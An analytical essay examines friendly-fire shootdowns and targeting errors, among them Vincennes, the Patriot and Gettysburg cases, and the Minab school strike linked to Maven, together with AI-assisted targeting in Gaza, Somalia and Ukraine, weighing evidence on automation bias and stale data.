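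A press report archived by the AI Incident Database says the jet descended rapidly from 23,000 feet and was 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time, when the missile hit. The one-minute figure is rough, since covering 16 miles at 600 miles an hour would take just over a minute and a half. Either way, the crew had very little time to find out whether the object was a missile aimed at their radar.

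American and British officials emphasised different things. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In a statement to Parliament, Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, agreed that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence. But the Ministry of Defence listed those rules among the contributing factors, along with the classification criteria, firing doctrine, crew training, autonomous operation and IFF procedures. These findings are compatible because a crew can follow a dangerous rule.

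Less information is public about the F/A-18 shootdown. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings, in which it blamed operators at two Patriot batteries. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, both batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had broken launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how. The batteries' agreement may have looked like confirmation, but if they used the same classification rules, the second could easily repeat the first one's error.

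### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The general in charge of Fort Bliss, an air defence base, asked Army researchers to explain how Patriot crews had come to show what he called "absolute trust in automation". They studied the accident reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes what they found.

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its users learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training relied on rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key control posts.

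Automation had also gradually turned operators who once controlled the system by hand into supervisors who watched software do the work and were expected to handle whatever it could not. Hawley argues that designers paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were or whether people could do them. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also let officers' skill at keeping track of all the aircraft around them decline.

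This is a strong explanation of why crews accepted wrong labels, but it was made after the event, and the same drills and trust also preceded the successful engagements. Hawley's team set out to explain how the Army had reached that point, not to reconstruct each operator's actions, so their study can't show how much difference better training would have made to either shootdown.

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The roughly 60 Patriot units in the region could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they had made 3 million such observations, and the software had misclassified an aircraft as a missile once in a million, it would have reported three false missiles along with the nine real ones, so a quarter of its missile reports would have been wrong.

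IFF should have removed many of those errors, but the encrypted military version, Mode IV, performed very poorly. The board said training exercises had repeatedly shown this and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between Patriot and other air defence systems were also weak, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

The board recommended more operator control but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. In 2003, Patriot crews faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft, but the system was designed for a much heavier attack. More human control would do little harm in those conditions, but it could lead to deaths if dozens of missiles arrived together. The board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time.

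### USS Gettysburg

The US Navy had another friendly-fire shootdown in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. During a Houthi drone and missile attack, the cruiser Gettysburg, of the same class as Vincennes, shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. It also fired at a second jet and narrowly missed. The crew of the first jet ejected, and nobody was seriously injured.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew mistook the first jet, which was set up as a tanker, for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's pilot at first thought the ship's missile was heading for a Houthi weapon. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of mistakes that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet",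 but commanders understood what was happening too late to use it.

The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. In a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), it named three contributing causes: too little training with the carrier group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that crew members who see a mistake keep objecting until someone deals with it. On Vincennes, an officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody made the captain stop and consider it.

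Those three causes concern people and organisation, so they do not establish that the crew trusted faulty software. A person may have misread a correct display, the equipment may have supplied a bad track, or both may have happened. According to AP, regular missile attacks had stressed the Truman's crew, and other demands put pressure on its leaders. However, The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials repeatedly said the accident was preventable despite the pressure.

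### The drone at Port Shuaiba

Air defences can also fail by giving no warning. On 1 March 2026, in the opening hours of the war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit a US operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six Army Reserve soldiers. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* draws on a heavily redacted copy of the Army's nearly 400-page report. The report describes the wider attack as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. It says the defenders intercepted most of the incoming weapons but did not detect this drone.

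Both statements can easily be true in a saturation attack. If 300 drones arrive and the sensors miss 1% of them, three get through without warning even if the crews shoot down all the others. But the timing doesn't prove that overload was the cause. A gap in sensor coverage, or a drone flying too low for radar to detect, could produce the same result in a much smaller attack.

The Army concluded that "every effort was made to prevent injury and loss of life". Survivors and several bereaved families dispute this. Witnesses told CBS that the buildings were not fortified against attack drones and that medical supplies were inadequate. Soldiers said that before the war they had seen intelligence that the site was on an Iranian target list. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, a survivor, complained to Congress that senior officers had ignored warnings about thin fortifications and that the post had "no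 dedicated protection" against drones.

Some of these disagreements concern things the Army could not have changed on the day. Joey Amor, whose wife Nicole was among the dead, believed that a better plan might have saved her, but investigators told him that her injuries were too severe for any medical care to have helped. The dispute over fortification challenges the Army's conclusion more seriously. A thick wall protects people whether or not anyone detects the drone, so the intensity of the attack doesn't explain why the post lacked one. The inquiry ended in June, but the Army took months to brief the families, which did little to increase their confidence in it.

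### Over-trust, override or neither

| Case | What the system supplied | What failed | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes | Correct altitude and civil code, but no aircraft type | The crew misattributed a military code and did not check altitude | Mostly neither |
| Tornado | A wrong label | The crew accepted it, with no link to headquarters | Over-trust |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A wrong label at two batteries | Operators accepted it | Probably over-trust |
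| Gettysburg | Not established | The ship took friendly jets for missiles | Unresolved |
| Port Shuaiba | No detection | No warning reached the post | Neither |

None of the five is a clear case of a crew wrongly overriding good advice. Vincennes comes closest, because the crew acted against correct data that was available. But the errors that led to the shootdown began when an operator trusted an IFF reading without realising where it came from, and continued when officers trusted their colleagues. Port Shuaiba would count as automation bias only if people stayed exposed because they relied on an alarm that never sounded, which the published findings do not establish.

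In the Tornado case, the battery's crew followed wrong advice, but a more sceptical crew would have had few ways to check it. If a real anti-radiation missile would have killed them, firing on weak evidence could have seemed reasonable to them. A working radio would help such a crew much more than being told to be less trusting.

### The engagements nobody investigated

Accident inquiries usually begin with a disaster, so they rarely examine the times when crews trusted automation and were right. Correct decisions not to fire are also easy to overlook because they leave no wreckage. Some of these missing cases are on record for Patriot in 2003. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Patriot destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and that crews held fire on another six because of where those missiles were going to land.

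The error rate depends on what the shootdowns are compared with. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two of them against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. The 18% figure is the better guide to how far a crew should trust a "missile" label. The per-sortie figure is closer to the risk a pilot ran on each flight, although many sorties never came near a Patriot battery.

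In the month before the 1988 shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. The region's Oman control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July. Crews evidently let almost all civil traffic pass unchallenged. They may also have learned that an aircraft worth challenging was nearly always military, but the one shot down was an airliner.

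Because investigations usually follow disasters, it is also hard to tell how much each cause mattered. Investigators found stress on Vincennes and rote training in the Patriot units, but crews who made correct decisions probably had much the same stress and training. To measure the effect of either, researchers would have to compare crews who made mistakes with crews who did not. Vincennes routinely recorded most of its operators' button presses. Navies could pull similar recordings from a random sample of successful engagements and count how often someone checked the altitude, someone objected, or the crew made the correct decision only because the software was right.

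## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The strike killed more children than any other US targeting error this century.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders have no records like the Vincennes tapes against which to check accounts of the strike. The fullest account of the causes is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times in September. Officials involved in the inquiry spoke to the reporters anonymously and said they could share only some of what they knew. They described small failures that accumulated, with no single catastrophic decision.

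There is better evidence that American missiles hit the school. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes video of a Tomahawk striking nearby buildings and satellite images showing signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and the mistake was choosing it as a target.

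### Conflicting death tolls

Published death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports the breakdown of the 156 deaths that Minab's prosecutor announced in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher.

UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. ABC Color's *Misión ONU pide investigar posibles crímenes de guerra y de lesa humanidad* (2026) reports 179 deaths in Minab and a second strike, at Lamerd, combined. The UN mission attributed 22 of those to Lamerd, which leaves the same 157 for Minab. However, ABC Color gives 123 as the number of minors killed in both places. The prosecutor counted 120 pupils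 and the UN counted 123 children, so the difference could be a few children who were not enrolled, though this is a guess.

Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and Livingstone used the same total in March. But Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives the state media figure as 168 children and 14 teachers, which would make 182. The 168 may be a total that was mistaken for a count of children. In October, a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), still put the toll at 175, including 120 children. The prosecutor also counted 120 children, but 35 adults rather than the 55 implied by the letter.

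### An old label on a school

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful part of Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, and the building work seems to have finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website. The school still bordered the base, and according to an AP investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some of its pupils were the children of Guard officers while others came from local families.

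In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded a remark about them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. These details come from unnamed people cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report.

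The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that this imagery did not show the school. This is puzzling, because the imagery would date from about 2019, and a commercial satellite had already photographed the football pitch in 2018. The age may be approximate, or the officials may have had a poorer image. The school may also have been visible without anyone recognising it, in which case newer pictures alone might not have helped.

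The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to update it by hand. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called MIDB "unable to meet current needs". MIDB is still the authoritative source under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which was revised in April 2026.

MIDB also serves as the national database for no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack. A reviewer who compared the Minab target with the no-strike list may therefore have been comparing one part of MIDB with another. If nobody had recorded the school in MIDB, the comparison would have shown no conflict, and several careful reviewers could have missed the error for the same reason.

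Correcting such records takes a long time. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year. Staff could hardly have updated all the Iranian targets in the last days before a war, although they could have started with the buildings they planned to hit on the first day.

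### From the database to the strike list

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials involved in the inquiry said that order left less time to finalise targets. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. The Minab site, still labelled as a Guard facility, went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

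Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which included judging how well the targets fit an operation's aims. The officials said much of that work took several minutes with Maven. That figure covers only the preparation of lists, not the whole review by analysts, lawyers and commanders.

The lost hours might not have saved the school. Ten people working for six hours on 1,000 targets, for example, would have had 3.6 minutes for each. That is enough time to read a file, but the file was wrong. A quick internet search was also possible in that time and would probably have turned up the school, but only if someone had thought to check a site that looked like an ordinary naval facility.

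According to the officials, some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to do that kind of check, flagging stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. If their account is right, the lack of a warning led to the kind of automation bias that the survey experiments could not measure. But the officials referred only to "some personnel" and did not say whether those people handled the Minab file.

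A CNN report from July, relayed by Straight Arrow News, points to a different failure. Three unnamed sources said the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review, but that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike.

Both accounts could be true. The warnings may have appeared in the databases but not on the screens that Maven's users were watching, or the people who saw them may not have been the people who trusted Maven. A warning that a record is outdated is also much weaker than a warning that a wall has gone up and children are playing outside. If hundreds of records carried the same warning, commanders may have stopped paying attention to it. They could still easily have left the flagged buildings off the first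 day's list until someone had looked at a new picture.

Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan, especially in an operation launched by choice. Commanders wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but that is a weaker reason to rush a strike on a building than to rush one on a missile launcher.

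### The reviews that could have caught it

Under US doctrine, once a command has a target list, its commander may order target vetting, in which officials review any new imagery and disagreements about what a target is. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets in the run-up to the war. Either officials did not vet the Minab site, or they vetted it and missed the error.

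No member of a civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the site. The Biden administration had built up such teams after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. About 200 people across the military worked on civilian harm mitigation, according to former personnel who spoke to ProPublica. Hegseth's cuts removed roughly 90% of them. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though a few posts were later refilled. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had created to support the commands, shrank from more than thirty staff to seven.

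The officials attributed the missing review to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. If the staff had worked 12 hours a day for a week to check 1,000 targets, ten people would have had about 50 minutes per target, and one person about 5. The cuts would therefore have made a thorough check of every target impossible, but even one person could have examined the few dozen most doubtful buildings. A team of ten would still have caught nothing if planners had not involved it.

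The review had become routine but was not mandatory. It is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about this site, but it seems to have had a fairly good chance of doing so, because mapping the civilians around a target requires sources other than the target's own file, and the school was not hidden.

### Who was responsible for the error

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the terms of the contract.

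Palantir's defence is strong on the data, because its software did not mislabel the school and the note that could have corrected the label was in a government tool. The defence is weaker if it extends to how people used the platform. Software can work as designed while its users wrongly believe that it performs a particular check. The Pentagon's trainers were responsible for correcting that belief, and perhaps so was Palantir, whose staff include former senior officers working inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running.

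Former military officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people rather than AI for the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They argued that the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that people missed the new walls or failed to record the school. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information, and even Iranian business listings included the school.

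This account explains the wrong label well. But Albergotti was writing in mid-March, before officials had described how Central Command's staff relied on Maven. His claim about what AI could have noticed depends on someone having set it to search business listings or compare old and new images. He himself says that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed ones. If staff wrongly assumed that Maven was checking the records, they made a mistake about AI, and blaming only the people or only the AI misses this. Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, warned in the same article of "short-circuiting critical human review".

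The anonymous sources may also have motives for how they assign blame. Officers may prefer to blame software and staff cuts, while people close to the technology may prefer to blame the database. The surviving records could settle some of this, since they may show who opened the Minab file, for how long, which image was on the screen, and whether a warning was visible.

### The UN finding and the US response

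The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It found no evidence of military use of the school. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence. It said the United States had directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

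"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict, and the mission investigates but does not try anyone. It also worked without American cooperation. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

The finding of recklessness depends on what the people who approved the strike knew. A remark that had sat unread in a separate tool since 2019 is poor evidence that a commander in 2026 knew of a risk. CNN's sources say commanders saw and disregarded warnings, which would be much better evidence if the Minab record contained one.

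The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to a US "targeting error", according to *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026). President Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposely attacked the school. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the mission's finding, because someone can act recklessly without intending to hit a school. In July, he said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The White House said that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had accomplished nothing for human rights. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and the Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report.

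The Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for several months by September, according to the officials. In October, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing, while members of Congress tried to force the report's release. As of 22 November, the government had still not named the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting in The Atlantic.

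### What AI changed

The Kabul strike shows that people can make a similar mistake without software proposing the target. US personnel watched an aid worker's car by drone for hours and mistook him for an Islamic State bomber. They gave this one target far more attention than anyone could have given each of 1,000 targets in Iran, so more time for human review would not have guaranteed a correct decision about Minab.

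But the two mistakes differ in ways that matter for prevention. In Kabul, people misread current information, and waiting seemed dangerous because they feared an imminent bombing. A second analyst watching the same video might have made the same mistake. In Minab, the information was old and the building could not move. A recent photograph or a search for the school's name would probably have exposed the error.

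A closer precedent is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The embassy had moved, US databases still had its old address, and the checks meant to protect it relied on those databases. Stale data can therefore go unnoticed by a large staff even when no AI is involved.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Maven probably contributed by moving an old record into a list of recommended targets within minutes, when staff had little time to question it. Some of them seem to have assumed the record was sound because Maven had not flagged it. The software may also have made such a large first-day list possible. Planners might have left Minab off a shorter list, but this is uncertain because they gave priority to the Guard's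 navy.

### The check added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir built a function into Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it and flags inconsistencies and errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. That person gave no number, and no figures for false alarms or missed errors are public.

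Whether the function would have caught the Minab error depends on which sources it can search. If it searches only the file and MIDB, it might flag the age of the imagery, but it could not find a school that neither of them mentions. It would need access to new satellite images, public sources, or the unconnected tool containing the analyst's remark. Some targeting experts want automated checks against sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any conflict, and the Pentagon introduced a similar AI effort in late June.

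Suppose 50 of 5,000 target files describe a civilian building as military. A check that catches 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 5% of the accurate files would produce about 290 warnings, 40 of which would identify real errors. At half an hour each, staff would need about 145 hours to examine them all, or about a day and a half for ten people working long shifts. That would be a good use of software, but it would miss the other ten errors, and staff would have more reason than they had in February to believe that Maven had checked those files.

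## Records of whole campaigns in Gaza, Somalia, Ukraine and Iran

The Minab strike was one of thousands, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen or whether software makes them more common. Whole campaigns include enough strikes to study both questions, but most of the public evidence comes from casualty monitors, reporters and anonymous officers. Armies also tended to change their rules or weapons at about the same time as their software, which makes the software's effect hard to isolate.

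### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli air force ran out of targets in Gaza during the fighting of 2014. In 2019 the military set up a targeting directorate to prevent this, but the air force ran out again in 2021. The directorate uses a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that resemble known enemy sites. It recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on.

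Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that people had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 the new system produced 100 a day, half of which the air force attacked. By another count, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel. Kohavi's rate would give 550 over the war's 11 days, so the figures conflict unless he was counting the work of the whole directorate.

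After that war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel's training data included examples of targets, but that staff had thrown away the material on places analysts had examined and rejected. Without those examples, a model is unlikely to learn to tell a weapons store from an ordinary warehouse, and its developers lack the cases they need to measure false alarms.

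In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazines +972 and Local Call that Lavender, a database of people, had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved it for wide use after checking a sample and finding that 90% of the entries were right. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to +972, officers mostly used that time to confirm that the target was a man.

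If the 90% figure held for the whole list, 3,700 of the men on it did not belong there. Checking the target's sex would catch a mistaken listing only if the target was a woman. The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as membership, and it does not measure how many real members Lavender missed.

The Israeli military says it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently. Part of this dispute is about wording, because a database can also be used to recommend targets. The disagreement about how targets are reviewed is more serious, but both accounts could be true if the directives require an independent examination and officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Records of how long analysts kept each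 file open could show how common such short reviews were across the whole war, which six witnesses can't establish.

### Commanders' limits on civilian deaths

The same officers described rules that may have led to more deaths than Lavender's errors did. They told +972 that in the first weeks of the war the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in some strikes on senior commanders. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked men until they came home, where they were easier to hit. The air force often used unguided bombs against junior men because it did not want to use scarce precision weapons on them. An official who had worked on earlier Gaza operations told The Guardian that junior members' homes had not previously been targets.

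In December 2024 The New York Times emphasized those rules, reporting that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said it had acted lawfully. The people who approved strikes often expected civilian deaths, since the target files for private homes listed the number of civilians a strike would probably kill.

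Limits on bystander deaths can matter more than mistakes in the target list, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes on men at home, 10% of the men are civilians listed by mistake, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians. If the air force removed the mistakes from the list and skipped those 100 strikes, 4,500 bystanders would still die. If the mistakes remained but commanders limited the 1,000 strikes to an average of one bystander death each, 1,100 civilians would die.

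The software still mattered, because a rule allowing strikes on junior members has little effect until someone can name and find thousands of them. By mid-December 2023, Israel said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza. AI probably helped to supply the targets and the looser rules permitted strikes on them, so there is no sensible way to attribute a share of the deaths to each.

### Somalia before and after Maven

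According to Manson's book, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, compares the two years up to that month with the two years after it. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per 100 strikes, which is calculated from those figures.

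| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the extra deaths came from the extra strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so deadlier strikes account for only about 19 of the 79 deaths.

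The remaining gap is statistically weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in four.

The rise in deaths per strike also depends on where the line between the earlier and later periods falls. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* describes a strike on 6 December 2017 that, according to Amnesty International, killed five civilians. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations there, rejects Amnesty's conclusions. If Airwars counts those five deaths in the later period, moving the strike to the earlier period would reduce the rise from 32% to about 5%. If Airwars counts them in the earlier period, moving the strike to the later period would increase the rise to about 72%.

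The US also changed its rules for strikes in Somalia, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In 2017 President Trump loosened that standard by declaring part of the country an "area of active hostilities". The Pentagon also moved approval away from the White House and allowed lower-level officers to authorise strikes (Oladipo, 2026, *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*).

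Strikes surged in April 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived, according to Amnesty's account in Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven cannot have caused that increase because it had not yet arrived. A fairer test would compare those eight months with the period after it arrived, because the looser rules applied to both, though the earlier period would include few strikes.

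Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and the harm commanders could accept. The investigation also found that night strikes accounted for the largest share of casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, explained that a target may be easier to find at home at night, but his children are also more likely to be there. The same problem arose with the strikes on homes in Gaza.

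### How reliable the Somalia counts are

It is often unclear who carried out a strike. According to a news report archived by News Sniffer, a UN analysis covered 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, almost the same period as Shabibi's "before". The UN described only 14 of them as "US supported" and blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of the 57 civilian casualties. Airwars attributes 64 strikes to the United States over roughly those years. *Appendix A* (2023), an earlier extract of Airwars data, lists 329 likely US strikes, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245, leaving about a quarter unconfirmed.

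The death counts also change as research continues. In February 2020, The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reported that Airwars had found 71 to 139 civilian deaths since 2007, while AFRICOM acknowledged two. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years. Airwars has presumably added cases or revised old ones, and if it found more evidence for later strikes than for earlier ones, that alone would produce a rise.

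Counts of civilian deaths also depend on where investigators can work. AFRICOM said in 2019 that none of its 110 strikes in Somalia since June 2017 had killed or injured a civilian. Amnesty found credible evidence that five of the strikes had killed 14 civilians. Its adviser Brian Castner told The Nation that its researchers could investigate only Lower Shabelle, a region near the capital. Amnesty's findings contradict AFRICOM's claim, but they are a poor basis for estimating the average number of civilian deaths per strike because Amnesty did not pick the five strikes at random.

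It is also uncertain how much anyone used Maven. The analysts who received the first algorithms in Somalia soon switched them off, so some strikes in the "after" period may have involved no AI. The United States keeps the number of AI-assisted strikes secret. Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain, and at times below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers had collected their first training footage there.

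Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes AI's role nearly impossible to establish. He is right in his narrower conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. This is a problem for Palantir, whose spokesperson responded to the findings by calling Maven critical to protecting civilians. But his headline in The Intercept, that civilian deaths rose when the military implemented AI, suggests that AI caused the rise, which can't be established from these numbers.

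### Ukraine's maps and gunnery software

Ukraine's army has three well-known programs for passing targets to gunners, and much of their speed comes from connecting people rather than from AI. Delta is a shared online map on which drone crews and observers mark enemy positions. In GIS Arta, a spotter enters a target's coordinates, and the software finds guns within range and assigns the target to one or more crews. Kropyva runs on a gunner's tablet, shows the map and calculates how to aim.

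Press reports in 2022 credited GIS Arta with cutting the time from spotting a target to firing from about 20 minutes to about one. That figure is probably a best case, and it doesn't measure how often the shells hit or whether the targets were real.

Manson described a slower example with more steps in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. US staff identified what they believed was a mobile Russian missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. That is fast enough to hit a launcher that stays put for half an hour. The Americans called such tips "points of interest" instead of targets to avoid becoming direct participants in the war. But this is a single success that Manson heard about from her sources, and tips that arrived too late or concerned decoys would be less memorable.

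The programs fail in different ways when a link goes down. Delta's users stop receiving new reports, so their map goes out of date. GIS Arta can't send jobs to disconnected crews. A gunner can still calculate a shot on a tablet with stored maps, but someone has to give the coordinates by radio or telephone, which takes longer and makes it easier to mishear a digit.

On 24 July 2025, the satellite internet service Starlink failed along the whole front for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that crews had flown missions without video feeds. The outage shows how much the army depends on this one service. No one has published a count of the targets that escaped or the shells that fell in the wrong place during those hours, so it is unclear how well the older methods worked as a substitute.

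Faster communication also doesn't help find hidden vehicles. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He builds such systems, so he has little reason to understate what they can do.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

On the first day of the war with Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets from a list that Central Command had kept for years. Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says the pace then eased, partly to save expensive long-range missiles. The pace rose again between days 7 and 10, when damage to Iran's air defences let aircraft fly overhead with cheaper bombs. After that it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and staff probably added targets more slowly once they had exhausted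 the original list.

The first day's total is a poor measure of how many targets AI can find, because Maven sorted old targets and matched them with weapons. The school at Minab was one of those targets. Manson told Democracy Now! that the total was "not exclusively down to AI".

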